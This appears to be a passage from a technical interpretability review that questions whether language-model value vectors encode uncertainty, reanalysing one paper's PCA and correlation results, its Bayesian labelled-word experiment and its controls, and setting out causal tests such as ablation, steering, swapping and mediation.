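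Something similar could happen in ordinary text, where uncertain predictions probably often spread their probability over the same common words, such as "the" and "a". A direction that favours common words would then correlate with entropy, so a successful probe is weak evidence for a dedicated entropy signal. A strong correlation with PC1 is more surprising, because this explanation doesn't require entropy to follow the direction of greatest variation. PC1 could still reflect word frequency or position in the text.

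A useful baseline would replace the trained $W_V$ with a random matrix of the same size. If PC1 of the resulting vectors followed entropy just as closely, the ordering would come from the residual stream, and we would not need to explain it by how value vectors are trained.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Another possibility is that models represent a belief state, which is their full belief about the hidden states that produce their data. For a process with two hidden states, the beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) lie near opposite ends of the line of possible beliefs. Both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, while the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 1 bit. As in the five-state task, no single axis orders the beliefs by entropy.

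The main experiment behind this account is in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, where a linear projection recovered a fractal of possible beliefs. A projection fitted on 20% of the inputs also reproduced the fractal on the other 80%, and the projected points collapsed to the centre when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input. These checks show that the fractal was not just an artefact of fitting a flexible projection.

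In the same paper, the researchers used a second process to test whether the network represented more than its next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer about to see the first random bit and one about to see the second both give 0 and 1 equal probability, but they expect different bits afterwards. There are 36 possible belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all layers. They did not test whether the network used these representations to update its beliefs.

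Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, extended the account to value vectors. They trained a one-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens, each of which is evidence for a different state. When multiplied by the output matrix, the value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of the triangle of possible beliefs.

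An entropy axis cannot explain these clusters. In the plotted case, an observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees one token should assign a probability of 0.6 to one state and 0.2 to each of the others. The entropy is 1.37 bits whichever token it is, so the clusters differ in which state they favour but not in uncertainty. Differences in uncertainty appear when attention combines the value vectors. If recent tokens favour the same state, their vectors add up and the output moves towards a corner, where entropy is low. If the tokens conflict, the vectors partly cancel and the output stays near the centre. In this model, attention outputs can therefore reflect uncertainty about a sequence even though the value vectors only reflect individual tokens. Deeper models could differ because their later value vectors can carry context.

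Low dimensionality does not help determine whether the geometry reflects beliefs or entropy. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent hidden processes whose outputs were merged into single tokens. Representing every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. During training, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. The total uncertainty is the sum of the five processes' entropies, each of which depends on position in a different subspace.

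The evidence from more natural text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, slightly altered its activations. A 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from the text alone. A linear probe on its best layer predicted the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the current state 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer. But a model trained on text where the variable jumped to any state at random, instead of to a neighbour, still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original text. Most of the score therefore came from detecting traces of the current state, and only a small part from learning how the states follow one another.

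*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief-like shapes among features extracted from a model's activations. Several features that each detect one thing can look like a belief triangle when plotted together, so the main test was whether a point's full coordinates predicted the next token better than any single feature. Only one cluster of features had support from both prediction and intervention tests.

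### A transformer small enough to draw

PCA can hide how value vectors relate to a model's predictions. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) avoided PCA by training a one-layer transformer whose internal vectors have only two dimensions. The model reads sequences of plus signs and numbers from 0 to 10. After a plus sign, it must output the most recent even number, while the token after a number is random.

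The correct entropy therefore depends almost entirely on the last token. After a number, a plus sign has a probability of 0.3 and the eleven numbers share the rest equally, which gives an entropy of 3.30 bits. After a plus sign, the entropy is zero if an even number has already appeared.

Mahajne and Moldwin calculated the entropy of the output at every point on the plane. Entropy is high in the upper half and close to zero in much of the lower half, which has a zone for each even number. Before attention adds anything, plus signs already lie in the lower half and numbers generally lie in the upper half. Attention then adds a value vector that moves the plus sign into the zone for the correct even number.

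Mahajne and Moldwin also drew the value vectors on a map of the most likely token at each point. The vectors appeared in the same order as the zones for the even numbers, so they are arranged by which number they help to predict. In this model, the plus sign's embedding largely sets the level of confidence, and the value vector determines what the model is confident about. This is only one model trained on one simple task, but it shows that a network can have a clear entropy landscape even when its value vectors are not arranged by entropy.

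### Observations that would separate the accounts

The three accounts make different predictions about pairs of contexts at the same position in a sequence:

| Pair of contexts | Entropy axis | Next-token distribution only | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same entropy, different likely tokens | Same place on the axis | Different places | Different places |
| Same next-token distribution, different beliefs about the hidden state | Same place on the axis | Same place | Different places |

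The first comparison is decisive if it includes a third context with a different entropy. Suppose a direction in the value vectors gives the same reading for the beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the vectors contained only a linear copy of the belief, the reading would be $c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2$ plus a constant. The two readings can match only if $c_1 = c_2$, and because $b_1 + b_2 = 1$, the reading would then be the same for every belief, including (0.5, 0.5). The same holds for a linear copy of the difference between two logits. So if a direction gives matching readings for the two confident contexts and a different reading for the uncertain one, it must reflect something closer to entropy itself. Researchers would need to find the direction using one set of likely tokens and test it on another to rule out a coincidence of particular words.

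The second comparison separates beliefs from next-token predictions. The task with two random bits already allows this comparison, and its results favour beliefs, but they concern the residual stream, not value vectors. A test on value vectors must include earlier layers, because the last layer can discard any part of a belief that does not affect the next token.

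## How closely do value vectors follow entropy in large language models?

Nobody knows the correct entropy for ordinary text, so in their third paper Agarwal and colleagues compare value vectors with the entropy of each model's own predictions. Their main comparison covers nine language models with 410 million to 16 billion parameters. In all nine, the value vectors vary along far fewer directions than random vectors would. They report correlations between PC1 and entropy for three of the models, ranging from negligible to moderate. In a separate experiment, they test whether the value vectors move as evidence accumulates in the prompt.

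### One point per prompt

For the mixed set, Agarwal and colleagues collected 1,000 candidate prompts from Wikipedia, news, fiction, code and general-knowledge questions. They computed the model's next-token entropy for each prompt, sorted the candidates into five equal groups by entropy, and drew 15 prompts at random from each group, 75 in total. The groups depend on each model's entropies, so different models may have received different prompts. For the mathematics set, they filtered the candidates and applied "the same stratified procedure", but don't give the number of prompts.

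For each prompt, the researchers join the last-layer value vectors of the final token, one from each head, into a single data point. In Pythia-410M, 16 heads with 64 numbers each give a vector of 1,024 numbers. They standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a few coordinates with large values don't dominate the PCA. They run the PCA separately for each model and each set of prompts, so PC1 on mathematics prompts can be a different direction from PC1 on mixed prompts, even in the same model.

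### Dimensionality in nine models

The table gives the share of variance that the first two components explain together.

| Model | Mixed prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.8% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 20.4% | 50.2% |
| Pythia-12B | about 19% | about 90% |
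| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% |

Agarwal and colleagues set a threshold of 30% for counting value vectors as low-dimensional. Only Pythia-410M, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B pass it on mixed prompts, but all nine models pass it on mathematics prompts, where the share is at least 22 percentage points higher in seven of them. In their introduction, they give the share for single-domain prompts as about 70–95%, but five of the nine models fall short of 70%.

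The paper's wording also gets stronger as it goes on. When Agarwal and colleagues present the first three models, they call the effect of restricting the domain "model-dependent", since only Llama-3.2-1B shows it clearly. Later they call the low-dimensional structure "universal across architectures", and in the conclusion they write that restricting the domain "reliably" collapses the value vectors. The table supports a weaker claim, that narrower prompts usually give fewer dimensions. The size of the effect varies greatly, and in about half of the models a lot of variation remains outside the first two components.

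The share of variance along one direction can rise for reasons unrelated to entropy. Suppose the variance on mixed prompts is 20 units along one direction and 80 units spread over many others, mostly because of differences in topic. If the variance in the other directions falls to 30 units on mathematics prompts, the first direction's share doubles from 20% to 40%, even though the variance along it is unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics prompts also have a narrower range of words and sentence structures, and that they can't separate the effect of this from a change in how the model handles uncertainty.

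Their list of future work also includes testing whether the effect extends beyond "templated prompts". If the mathematics prompts followed templates, many would end in the same few tokens. The final token's value vector depends partly on which token it is, so a set in which half the prompts end in "=" and half in "is" could have a dominant PC1 that only separates the two endings. That component would also correlate with entropy if one ending usually had more plausible next tokens than the other.

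### The collapsed value vectors of Pythia-410M

Pythia-410M has by far the most concentrated value vectors, but the paper gives three sets of figures for it. In the main table, PC1 explains 79.6% of the variance on mixed prompts and 58.0% on mathematics prompts. A later passage gives 12–25% on mixed prompts and 81% on mathematics prompts. Another passage gives 84% for PC1 and 4.5% for PC2 without naming the prompts. The figures for Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B also conflict, but by less. Phi-2's first two components explain either 60.6% or 34% of the variance on mixed prompts, and Llama-3.2-1B's explain either 51.4% or 33.3%.

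The conflict matters for Pythia-410M because it reverses the result. According to the later passage, mathematics prompts make PC1 much more dominant. According to the main table, they make it less dominant. The participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of dimensions from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the components, shows the size of the change:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

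The main table gives a ratio of about 1.5 on mixed prompts and 2.0 on mathematics prompts. The value vectors lie almost exactly on a plane in both cases, but are closer to a line on the mixed prompts. The main table is probably more reliable because it includes confidence intervals and follows the protocol the paper describes.

The small size of Pythia-410M is a more promising explanation for the collapse than the one Agarwal and colleagues give, which is that its training text, the Pile, is relatively homogeneous. Pythia-12B trained on the same text, yet its first two components explain only about 19% of the variance on mixed prompts. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) links a loss of performance late in the training of small Pythia models to final-layer representations that crowd into a few directions, and suggests that the models' vectors have too few dimensions to predict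 a large vocabulary. This could also have affected the value vectors of Pythia-410M, though the paper's evidence concerns other activations. If so, the collapse would reflect a limitation of small models rather than a representation of uncertainty.

### How low-dimensional are ordinary activations?

To judge whether PC1 explains a surprising amount of variance, we need to know what it would explain by chance. Agarwal and colleagues compare it with a baseline of about 5%, which they derive from the rule that PC1 explains $1/d$ of the variance of random vectors with $d$ dimensions. For 1,024 dimensions, however, that rule gives 0.1%. It also applies only when there are many more prompts than dimensions. With $n$ prompts, the expected share is approximately

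$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^2$$

For 75 prompts and 1,024 dimensions, this baseline is (0.031 + 0.115)², or about 2%. In Llama-3.2-1B, only eight heads in each layer compute value vectors, so the joined vector has 512 dimensions and the baseline is about 2.5%. On mixed prompts, PC1 explains 36.6% of the variance, about 15 times the baseline, so the value vectors are clearly not random.

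But random vectors are a very weak baseline, because activations in trained language models are rarely close to random. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed Pythia and OLMo models through pretraining and found that the models' representations first collapsed, then spread over many more dimensions, and later became concentrated again. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports low-dimensional activations in every model tested, on prompts that called for commonsense, linguistic or conceptual reasoning. So a model's activations can occupy few dimensions on many kinds of task, whatever those dimensions encode.

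A few extreme coordinates sometimes account for a disproportionate share of the variance in a model's hidden states (the residual stream after a given layer). In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the single largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, and for between 1% and 17% in individual models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components could explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while models without such activations, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds of components.

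Standardising the value vectors does not remove this problem. Suppose one coordinate $a$ of the residual stream varies far more between prompts than all the others. Each coordinate of the value vector is a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, so it is roughly a constant times $a$. After standardisation, every coordinate of the value vector is close to $a$ or $-a$ in standard units, so PC1 explains nearly all the variance. To show that the concentration is specific to value vectors, researchers would have to compare it with the concentration in the residual stream on the same prompts.

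### Correlation with entropy

More direct evidence comes from the rank correlations between PC1 and next-token entropy:

| Model | Mixed prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | −0.51 |

If PC1 and entropy were unrelated, the correlation in a sample of $n$ prompts would vary around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For 75 prompts this is 0.12, so about 95% of chance correlations would lie between −0.23 and 0.23. All three correlations on mixed prompts are outside that range. Allowing for six comparisons widens the range to about ±0.31, and the correlations for Pythia-410M and Phi-2 are only just outside it.

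If the mathematics set also has 75 prompts, the correlations of −0.14 and 0.16 are indistinguishable from zero. Distinguishing them from zero would take about 200 prompts for −0.14 and about 150 for 0.16. For the correlation of −0.51 in Llama-3.2-1B, even 20 prompts would be enough. The evidence of a relationship is therefore good for Llama-3.2-1B on both sets and weaker for Pythia-410M and Phi-2 on mixed prompts, and there is none for those two models on mathematics.

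Agarwal and colleagues call the correlations "substantial" in all three models. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. On mixed prompts, entropy accounts for about 35% of the variation in PC1 ranks in Llama-3.2-1B, 12% in Phi-2 and 10% in Pythia-410M. Even in Llama-3.2-1B, most of the variation reflects something else. In the other two models, two prompts at the same point on PC1 could easily have very different entropies.

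The correlations also do not strengthen when the vectors become more concentrated. In Llama-3.2-1B, PC1 explains 36.6% of the variance on mixed prompts and 52.5% on mathematics prompts, but its correlation with entropy is slightly weaker on mathematics. Pythia-410M has the most concentrated value vectors of all the models and some of the weakest correlations. PC1 does not follow entropy more closely on mathematics prompts in any of the three models. It should if restricting the domain exposed an entropy axis that other variation had hidden, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

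### The change of sign in Llama-3.2-1B

Agarwal and colleagues argue that only the size of a correlation matters, because PCA does not determine the sign of a component. That is reasonable when comparing two models, but a change from 0.59 to −0.51 within one model needs more explanation, particularly since they say they choose the sign of PC1 once for each model.

The reversal is real if PC1 points in nearly the same direction on both sets. Prompts at one end of PC1 would then have high entropy in general text but low entropy in mathematics. Alternatively, the two PCAs may have found different directions, or the same direction with opposite signs. The angle between the two components would distinguish these cases, but the paper does not report it. If the reversal is real, a confidence measure based on PC1 and calibrated on general text would rank mathematics prompts roughly backwards.

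Ignoring the sign also makes weak results look stronger, because positive and negative chance correlations no longer cancel out in the average. For 75 prompts, the average absolute correlation between unrelated quantities is about 0.09, so 0.14 is not far above chance.

### Word frequency as a rival explanation

PC1 may correlate with entropy only because it follows word frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) summarises earlier work finding that the leading principal components of word embeddings encode word frequency. If the same holds for value vectors, PC1 might separate prompts ending in common words from those ending in rare ones. Since the last token alone predicts some of the entropy, PC1 would then correlate with entropy.

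This could produce correlations as large as the reported ones. If PC1 correlated at 0.8 with the frequency of the last token, and frequency correlated at 0.6 with entropy, PC1 would correlate with entropy at about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 even if the two had no other connection. Prompts with the same last token but different entropies would test this. For example, "The capital of France is" and "My favourite thing about France is" both end in "is", but the first has far fewer plausible continuations. If PC1 still ordered such prompts by entropy, the identity of the last token could not explain the ordering.

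### An experiment with labelled words

In the second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used prompts with $k$ = 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled examples, such as "happy is positive" and "sad is negative", followed by a query word. The labels matched the words' real sentiment 70% of the time.

To calculate how uncertain a model should be, they assume an unknown quantity $\theta$, the probability that a word is positive, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Labels are noisy. A positive word gets the label "positive" with probability 0.9, and a negative word gets it with probability 0.1. The probability of a positive label is therefore $0.9\theta + 0.1(1-\theta) = 0.1 + 0.8\theta$. After $a$ positive and $b$ negative labels, Bayes' rule gives

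$$p(\theta \mid a, b) \propto (0.1 + 0.8\theta)^a\,(0.9 - 0.8\theta)^b$$

After one positive label, this is the density $0.2 + 1.6\theta$, with a mean of 0.633. The probability that the next label is positive is then $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.633 = 0.607$, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.97 bits. A negative label after the positive one makes the distribution symmetrical again, so the probability returns to 0.5 and the entropy to 1 bit.

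Uncertainty about $\theta$ is a different quantity. Because $\theta$ is continuous, its entropy is zero when all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely and negative when some are more likely than others.

| Labels seen | Probability that the next label is positive | Entropy of the next label (bits) | Entropy of θ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 positive | 0.607 | 0.97 | −0.17 |
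| 1 positive, 1 negative | 0.500 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| 2 positive | 0.676 | 0.91 | −0.46 |
| 4 positive, 4 negative | 0.500 | 1.00 | −0.39 |
| 8 positive | 0.810 | 0.70 | −1.72 |

After four positive and four negative labels, an observer knows a fair amount about $\theta$, but the next label is as uncertain as it was at the start. Agarwal and colleagues describe their standard as the entropy of $\theta$ and write that it falls steadily as $k$ grows. It falls on average, but not in every prompt. For example, it rises from −0.17 to −0.05 bits when a negative label follows a positive one.

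They also report how far each model's predictive entropy is from this standard, with an average error of 0.31–0.44 bits in the first three models. If the standard is the entropy of $\theta$, the comparison makes little sense, because predictive entropy is never negative and the entropy of $\theta$ is never positive. If it is the entropy of the next label, the errors are large. With at most eight labels, that entropy always lies between 0.70 and 1 bit, so a constant guess of 1 bit would be wrong by at most 0.30 bits, which is less than the average error of any of the first three models.

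If the prompt ends with the query word, as the description implies, the natural next token is "is". After eight examples, a model can be almost certain of that token, whatever it has learned about the labels. Unless the researchers calculated entropy over only the two label words, a fall in entropy would partly reflect the model's recognition of the format.

### Movement along PC1

Agarwal and colleagues combined the value vectors from all values of $k$ and computed their first principal component (PC1). Its correlation with the Bayesian entropy was between 0.65 and 0.80 in absolute value in each of the first three models. Its correlation with the number of examples varied more, from 0.86 in Pythia-410M to 0.60 in Phi-2 and 0.32 in Llama-3.2-1B. They give the number of prompts as 250 in total in one place and 250 for each $k$ in another, but all these correlations are well outside the range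 expected by chance with either number.

These correlations are easy to distinguish from zero but much harder to interpret. The comparison includes prompts with no examples, which are only a word long. If PC1 only separated those prompts from the rest and was random within each group, its rank correlation with $k$ would still be 0.49. The correlation in Llama-3.2-1B is lower than this. The correlations in Phi-2 and Pythia-410M are higher, so PC1 must put the prompts that do contain examples in some order. But prompts with more examples are also longer, so that order could reflect length.

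The results for Pythia-410M suggest that PC1 follows the number of examples more closely than the model's uncertainty. In the baseline runs for their intervention experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found correlations of only 0.27–0.32 between PC1 and predictive entropy on these prompts, compared with 0.86 between PC1 and $k$. If PC1 encoded the model's confidence, it should correlate more strongly with entropy than with $k$.

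The ranking of the models also changes between the two experiments. On mixed prompts, the correlation with entropy is strongest in Llama-3.2-1B and weakest in Pythia-410M. On labelled words, PC1 follows $k$ most closely in Pythia-410M and least closely in Llama-3.2-1B. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the evidence moves the value vectors along the same axis that encodes entropy in ordinary text. But they computed PC1 separately for the labelled words, so it may be a different direction. They could test this by measuring whether the labelled words move the vectors along the PC1 computed from the mixed prompts.

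### What the controls rule out

Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations with three changes to the prompts:

- shuffling the labels among the examples;
- replacing words with unrelated tokens;
- masking the examples and leaving only the query word.

Under their own model, shuffling the labels leaves the posterior unchanged, so they were wrong to predict that it would remove all usable evidence and return the posterior to its starting point. The formula for $p(\theta \mid a, b)$ contains only the numbers of positive and negative labels, and shuffling changes neither. If "happy is positive, sad is negative" becomes "happy is negative, sad is positive", there is still one label of each kind. A signal that tracked this posterior should therefore move just as much with shuffled labels as with the original ones.

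The researchers report little or no movement along PC1 after shuffling. This is evidence that PC1 does not track the posterior they calculated, although they count it as support for their account. The result does rule out the possibility that PC1 depends only on prompt length or on the number of examples, because shuffled prompts are exactly as long as the originals and contain the same tokens.

The models may instead have responded to whether the labels fit the words. A reader who sees "happy is positive, sad is negative" is likely to infer that labels follow sentiment and to expect "positive" after "joyful". If the reader initially treats every rate of fit as equally likely, then after two fitting labels the probability that the next one fits is 3/4, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The Bayesian model in the paper does not use the words and gives 1 bit. Shuffling breaks the match between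 words and labels, so it would remove the reader's evidence without changing the paper's posterior. The flat result is more consistent with the reader's inference than with the paper's model.

Sensitivity to order is a less likely explanation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models give evidence more or less weight depending on its position in the prompt, although its order should not matter. Such weighting could change the result for a single shuffled prompt. But if the original order was also random, the effects should be similar in both conditions and could not flatten the average.

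The flat result is also odd for small numbers of examples. Shuffling labels within a prompt changes nothing when the prompt has no examples or only one, so any movement in PC1 between $k=0$ and $k=1$ must be the same in the original and shuffled conditions. Either nearly all the movement in the original prompts came from later examples, or the researchers did something other than shuffle labels within each prompt, such as drawing new labels at random.

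Replacing words left the movement along PC1 intact, but the researchers replaced the sentiment words according to the paper's main text and the labels according to a figure caption. If they replaced the labels, the result agrees with the shuffling control, because a model could still learn that happy words go with one symbol and sad words with another. If they replaced the sentiment words with random tokens, the model had no match between word and label to learn, and it is hard to see why shuffling should have mattered in the original prompts.

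Under Bayes' rule, renaming the symbols should make no difference, but in trained transformers it sometimes does. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a small transformer to judge whether a mapping between 16 numbers was a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The average entropy error was 0.12 bits when the tokens were the numbers themselves and 1.28 bits when the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, even though each sequence began with a key to their order. Robustness to new labels would therefore be a real finding about the language models, if the control tested for it.

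Masking the examples adds little evidence. If only the query word remains, prompts for different values of $k$ differ only in that word, so no explanation predicts that PC1 would move.

A more informative control would hold $k$ fixed and vary the mix of labels. For prompts of the same length, eight positive labels give an entropy of 0.70 bits for the next label, while four positive and four negative labels give 1 bit. Researchers could make both kinds of prompt once with labels that fit the words and once with labels that do not. If PC1 followed the label counts, that would support the paper's Bayesian model, and if it followed the fit, the simpler reading.

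### The failure in DeepSeek-V2-Lite

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, PC1 had almost no correlation with the Bayesian entropy (ρ of about −0.03) or the number of examples (−0.01). The model's predictive entropy was also the furthest from the Bayesian standard, with an average error of 0.59 bits, compared with 0.23 bits in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet mathematics prompts concentrated its value vectors much as they did in other models, raising the share of variance in the first two components from 14.1% to 39.1%. This is another case where value vectors concentrate in a few dimensions without being ordered by uncertainty.

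Agarwal and colleagues blame the model's attention mechanism, multi-head latent attention. It compresses the residual stream at each position from 2,048 numbers to 512 and computes both keys and values from the compressed version. They conclude that the low-dimensional structure forms during training, but that the compression prevents the model from using it to update on evidence in the prompt.

Compression of the values cannot fully explain DeepSeek-V2-Lite's failure, because the joined value vector of Llama-3.2-1B also has only 512 numbers, yet its PC1 had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the Bayesian entropy. The shared compression of keys and values might still matter, since it could affect where attention goes. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Because it is the only model with latent attention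 in the comparison, the researchers can't tell which feature caused the failure, or whether the model just handled these prompts badly.

### Evidence from other work

No independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the value-vector measurements. The closest independent evidence is in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines hidden states in six models, each state a vector of 768 to 2,048 numbers. A spectral embedding, which places similar points near each other, arranged each model's final-layer states along a parabolic arc, and entropy changed smoothly along it.

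The smooth change in entropy is a more important finding than the parabola, which is partly a product of the method. When points form a simple line, with position $t$ running from 0 to 1, the first two coordinates of a spectral embedding are approximately $\cos(\pi t)$ and $\cos(2\pi t)$. Since $\cos(2\pi t) = 2\cos^2(\pi t) - 1$, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, and the points fall on a parabola even if the original line was straight. The parabola therefore shows that one ordering dominates the similarities between states, but not that the states lie on a parabola in the original space.

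The same paper estimates that the final-layer states have about 15 to 22 dimensions, so the arc leaves out most of their structure. The plots show some of that structure, with low-entropy states in dense clusters and high-entropy states near the boundaries between them. We would expect this if position mainly encodes which token is likely, because a state deep inside a cluster would strongly favour one token, while a state near a boundary would be split between several.

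These results concern hidden states, which may not have the same geometry as value vectors. An ordering by entropy is also less surprising in the final hidden state, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that state.

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, two of the trilogy's three authors returned to Bayesian inference in large models, but examined outputs rather than value vectors. Dalal and colleagues found that leading language models updated in broadly the right direction, but with errors about 55 times as large as those of a small transformer trained for the task. They treat this ratio as rough because they could see only the large models' five most likely tokens. Filbry and colleagues likewise found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, and that reasoning and the ability to run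 code greatly improved the results. The value-vector experiments measure a single forward pass without such reasoning, so a Bayesian posterior may be a poor standard for them. Comparing PC1 with the model's own entropy avoids that problem, but the reported correlation on labelled words in Pythia-410M is only about 0.3.

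## What would show that a model uses an entropy signal?

A good probe, or a strong correlation with PC1, shows that the activations contain information about entropy, but not that anything later in the network responds to it. An activation that predicts entropy could be like a speedometer needle, which predicts a car's speed almost perfectly but doesn't make the car go faster when pushed.

To test whether a model causally uses an entropy signal, researchers have to change the signal while the model runs. They can use ablation, steering, swapping and mediation analysis, listed in increasing order of how much a positive result would establish. In the formulas below, $h$ is an activation vector, such as the last-layer value vectors of the final token, $\mu$ is its average over many prompts, and $a$ is a unit vector along the entropy axis. A prompt's coordinate on the axis is $z = (h-\mu)\cdot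 a$.

### Ablation

An ablation sets the coordinate to its average and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

$$h' = h - z\,a$$

If the model uses the coordinate to set its confidence, ablating the coordinate should bring the model's output entropies on different prompts closer together. For example, entropy might rise from 0.5 to 1.2 bits on one prompt and fall from 3 to 2.3 bits on another. If both rise, the ablation may simply have disrupted the model. Convergence would show that the output depends on the coordinate for these prompts, but the coordinate still might not represent uncertainty, because losing other information can change entropy too.

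*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this formula to test whether a direction that separates two languages also controls which language a model writes. Without ablation, 89% of the characters in Qwen 3.5-2B's Chinese text were Chinese. Ablating the direction in early and middle layers barely changed this share, but ablating it in the last layer reduced it to 18%. Srivastav concludes that the direction contributes to the choice of language, but not that the model strictly needs it.

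Some researchers set a component to zero instead of its average, which can push it far outside its normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every such change on one scale. Suppose a component has the value $a_A$ on prompt A and $a_B$ on a contrasting prompt B. Setting it to $v$ while the model runs on A gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a_B-a_A}, \qquad m = \frac{a_A+a_B}{2}$$

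The dose is +1 at A's own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at B's value. If A's value is 5 and B's is 3, setting the component to zero gives a dose of −4, which is far past B. On an entropy axis, this ablation would in effect be strong steering.

### Steering

Steering moves the coordinate by a chosen amount $c$:

$$h' = h + c\,a$$

A change in entropy is better evidence if researchers predicted its size. They can base the prediction on how entropy varies with $z$ when the model runs normally. If entropy rises by 0.5 bits per unit of $z$, changing $z$ by −2, −1, 1 and 2 should change entropy by −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 bits. If entropy rises whichever way $z$ is moved, the intervention is probably disrupting the model.

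Ahmad and colleagues ran a test of this kind on true-or-false judgements. In each of four language models, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the difference between the two verdicts. They varied the dose to these neurons and measured how later components responded. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The relationship was linear only between −1 and +1, the range of normal activations. The response levelled off at more extreme doses, so a dose-response test should stay within the values that real prompts produce.

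A successful prediction would show that the model can respond to the signal in the right direction and by the right amount. But because the researchers made the change themselves, the result would not show how much of the normal difference in entropy between prompts comes from this signal.

### Swapping the signal between two prompts

A swap gives prompt A the coordinate that the model computed for prompt B:

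$$h_A' = h_A + (z_B - z_A)\,a$$

The size of the change is then one that occurs naturally. The result can be expressed as a slope, the share of the entropy difference between the prompts that moves with the coordinate:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{H_{A \leftarrow B} - H_A}{H_B - H_A}$$

Suppose A has an output entropy of 0.5 bits and B has 3 bits. If A's entropy rises to 3 bits when A receives B's coordinate, the slope is 2.5/2.5 = 1, and the coordinate alone can produce the whole difference. If A's entropy rises only to 0.6 bits, the slope is 0.1/2.5 = 0.04. The coordinate has an effect, but something else must produce almost all of the difference.

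A single pair is weak evidence, so researchers would average the slope over many pairs. The two members of each pair should match in length and final token. Otherwise the swap could transfer information about the token or its position, both of which can correlate with entropy.

### Mediation

Mediation analysis compares the effect of the coordinate with the effects of larger parts of the network. In this invented example, the model runs on A and receives progressively more of B's activations:

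| What A receives from B | Entropy (bits) | Change (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | – |
| Coordinate on the axis | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| All last-layer value vectors of the final token | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Final residual stream of the final token | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The last row always gives the full difference, because the model computes its prediction from that row's vector alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* and recommend comparing the effect of any direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation vector at the same site. In the example, the axis carries 90% of the value vectors' effect, which is strong evidence that it is the part of them that matters. But the value vectors carry only 40% of the total difference, so the other 60% must reach the output by other routes.

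The reverse experiment runs the model on B with the coordinate held at A's value. If the effects are additive, B's entropy should fall by 0.9 bits, from 3.0 to 2.1. If it stays at 3.0, the coordinate can raise A's entropy, but B has another source for the same information. If the two experiments agree, they would support the strongest conclusion, that a measured share of the normal differences in entropy passes through this signal.

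### Changing entropy without changing the answer

An uncertainty signal should change how confident a model is without changing how it ranks tokens. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, an entropy of 1.16 bits. Steering might change these to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, or to 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20. The entropy is 1.47 bits in both cases, but in the second the most likely token has also changed.

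The first change is what raising the temperature to 2 would do. Temperature $\tau$ divides every logit by the same number, which is equivalent to

$$p_i' \propto p_i^{1/\tau}$$

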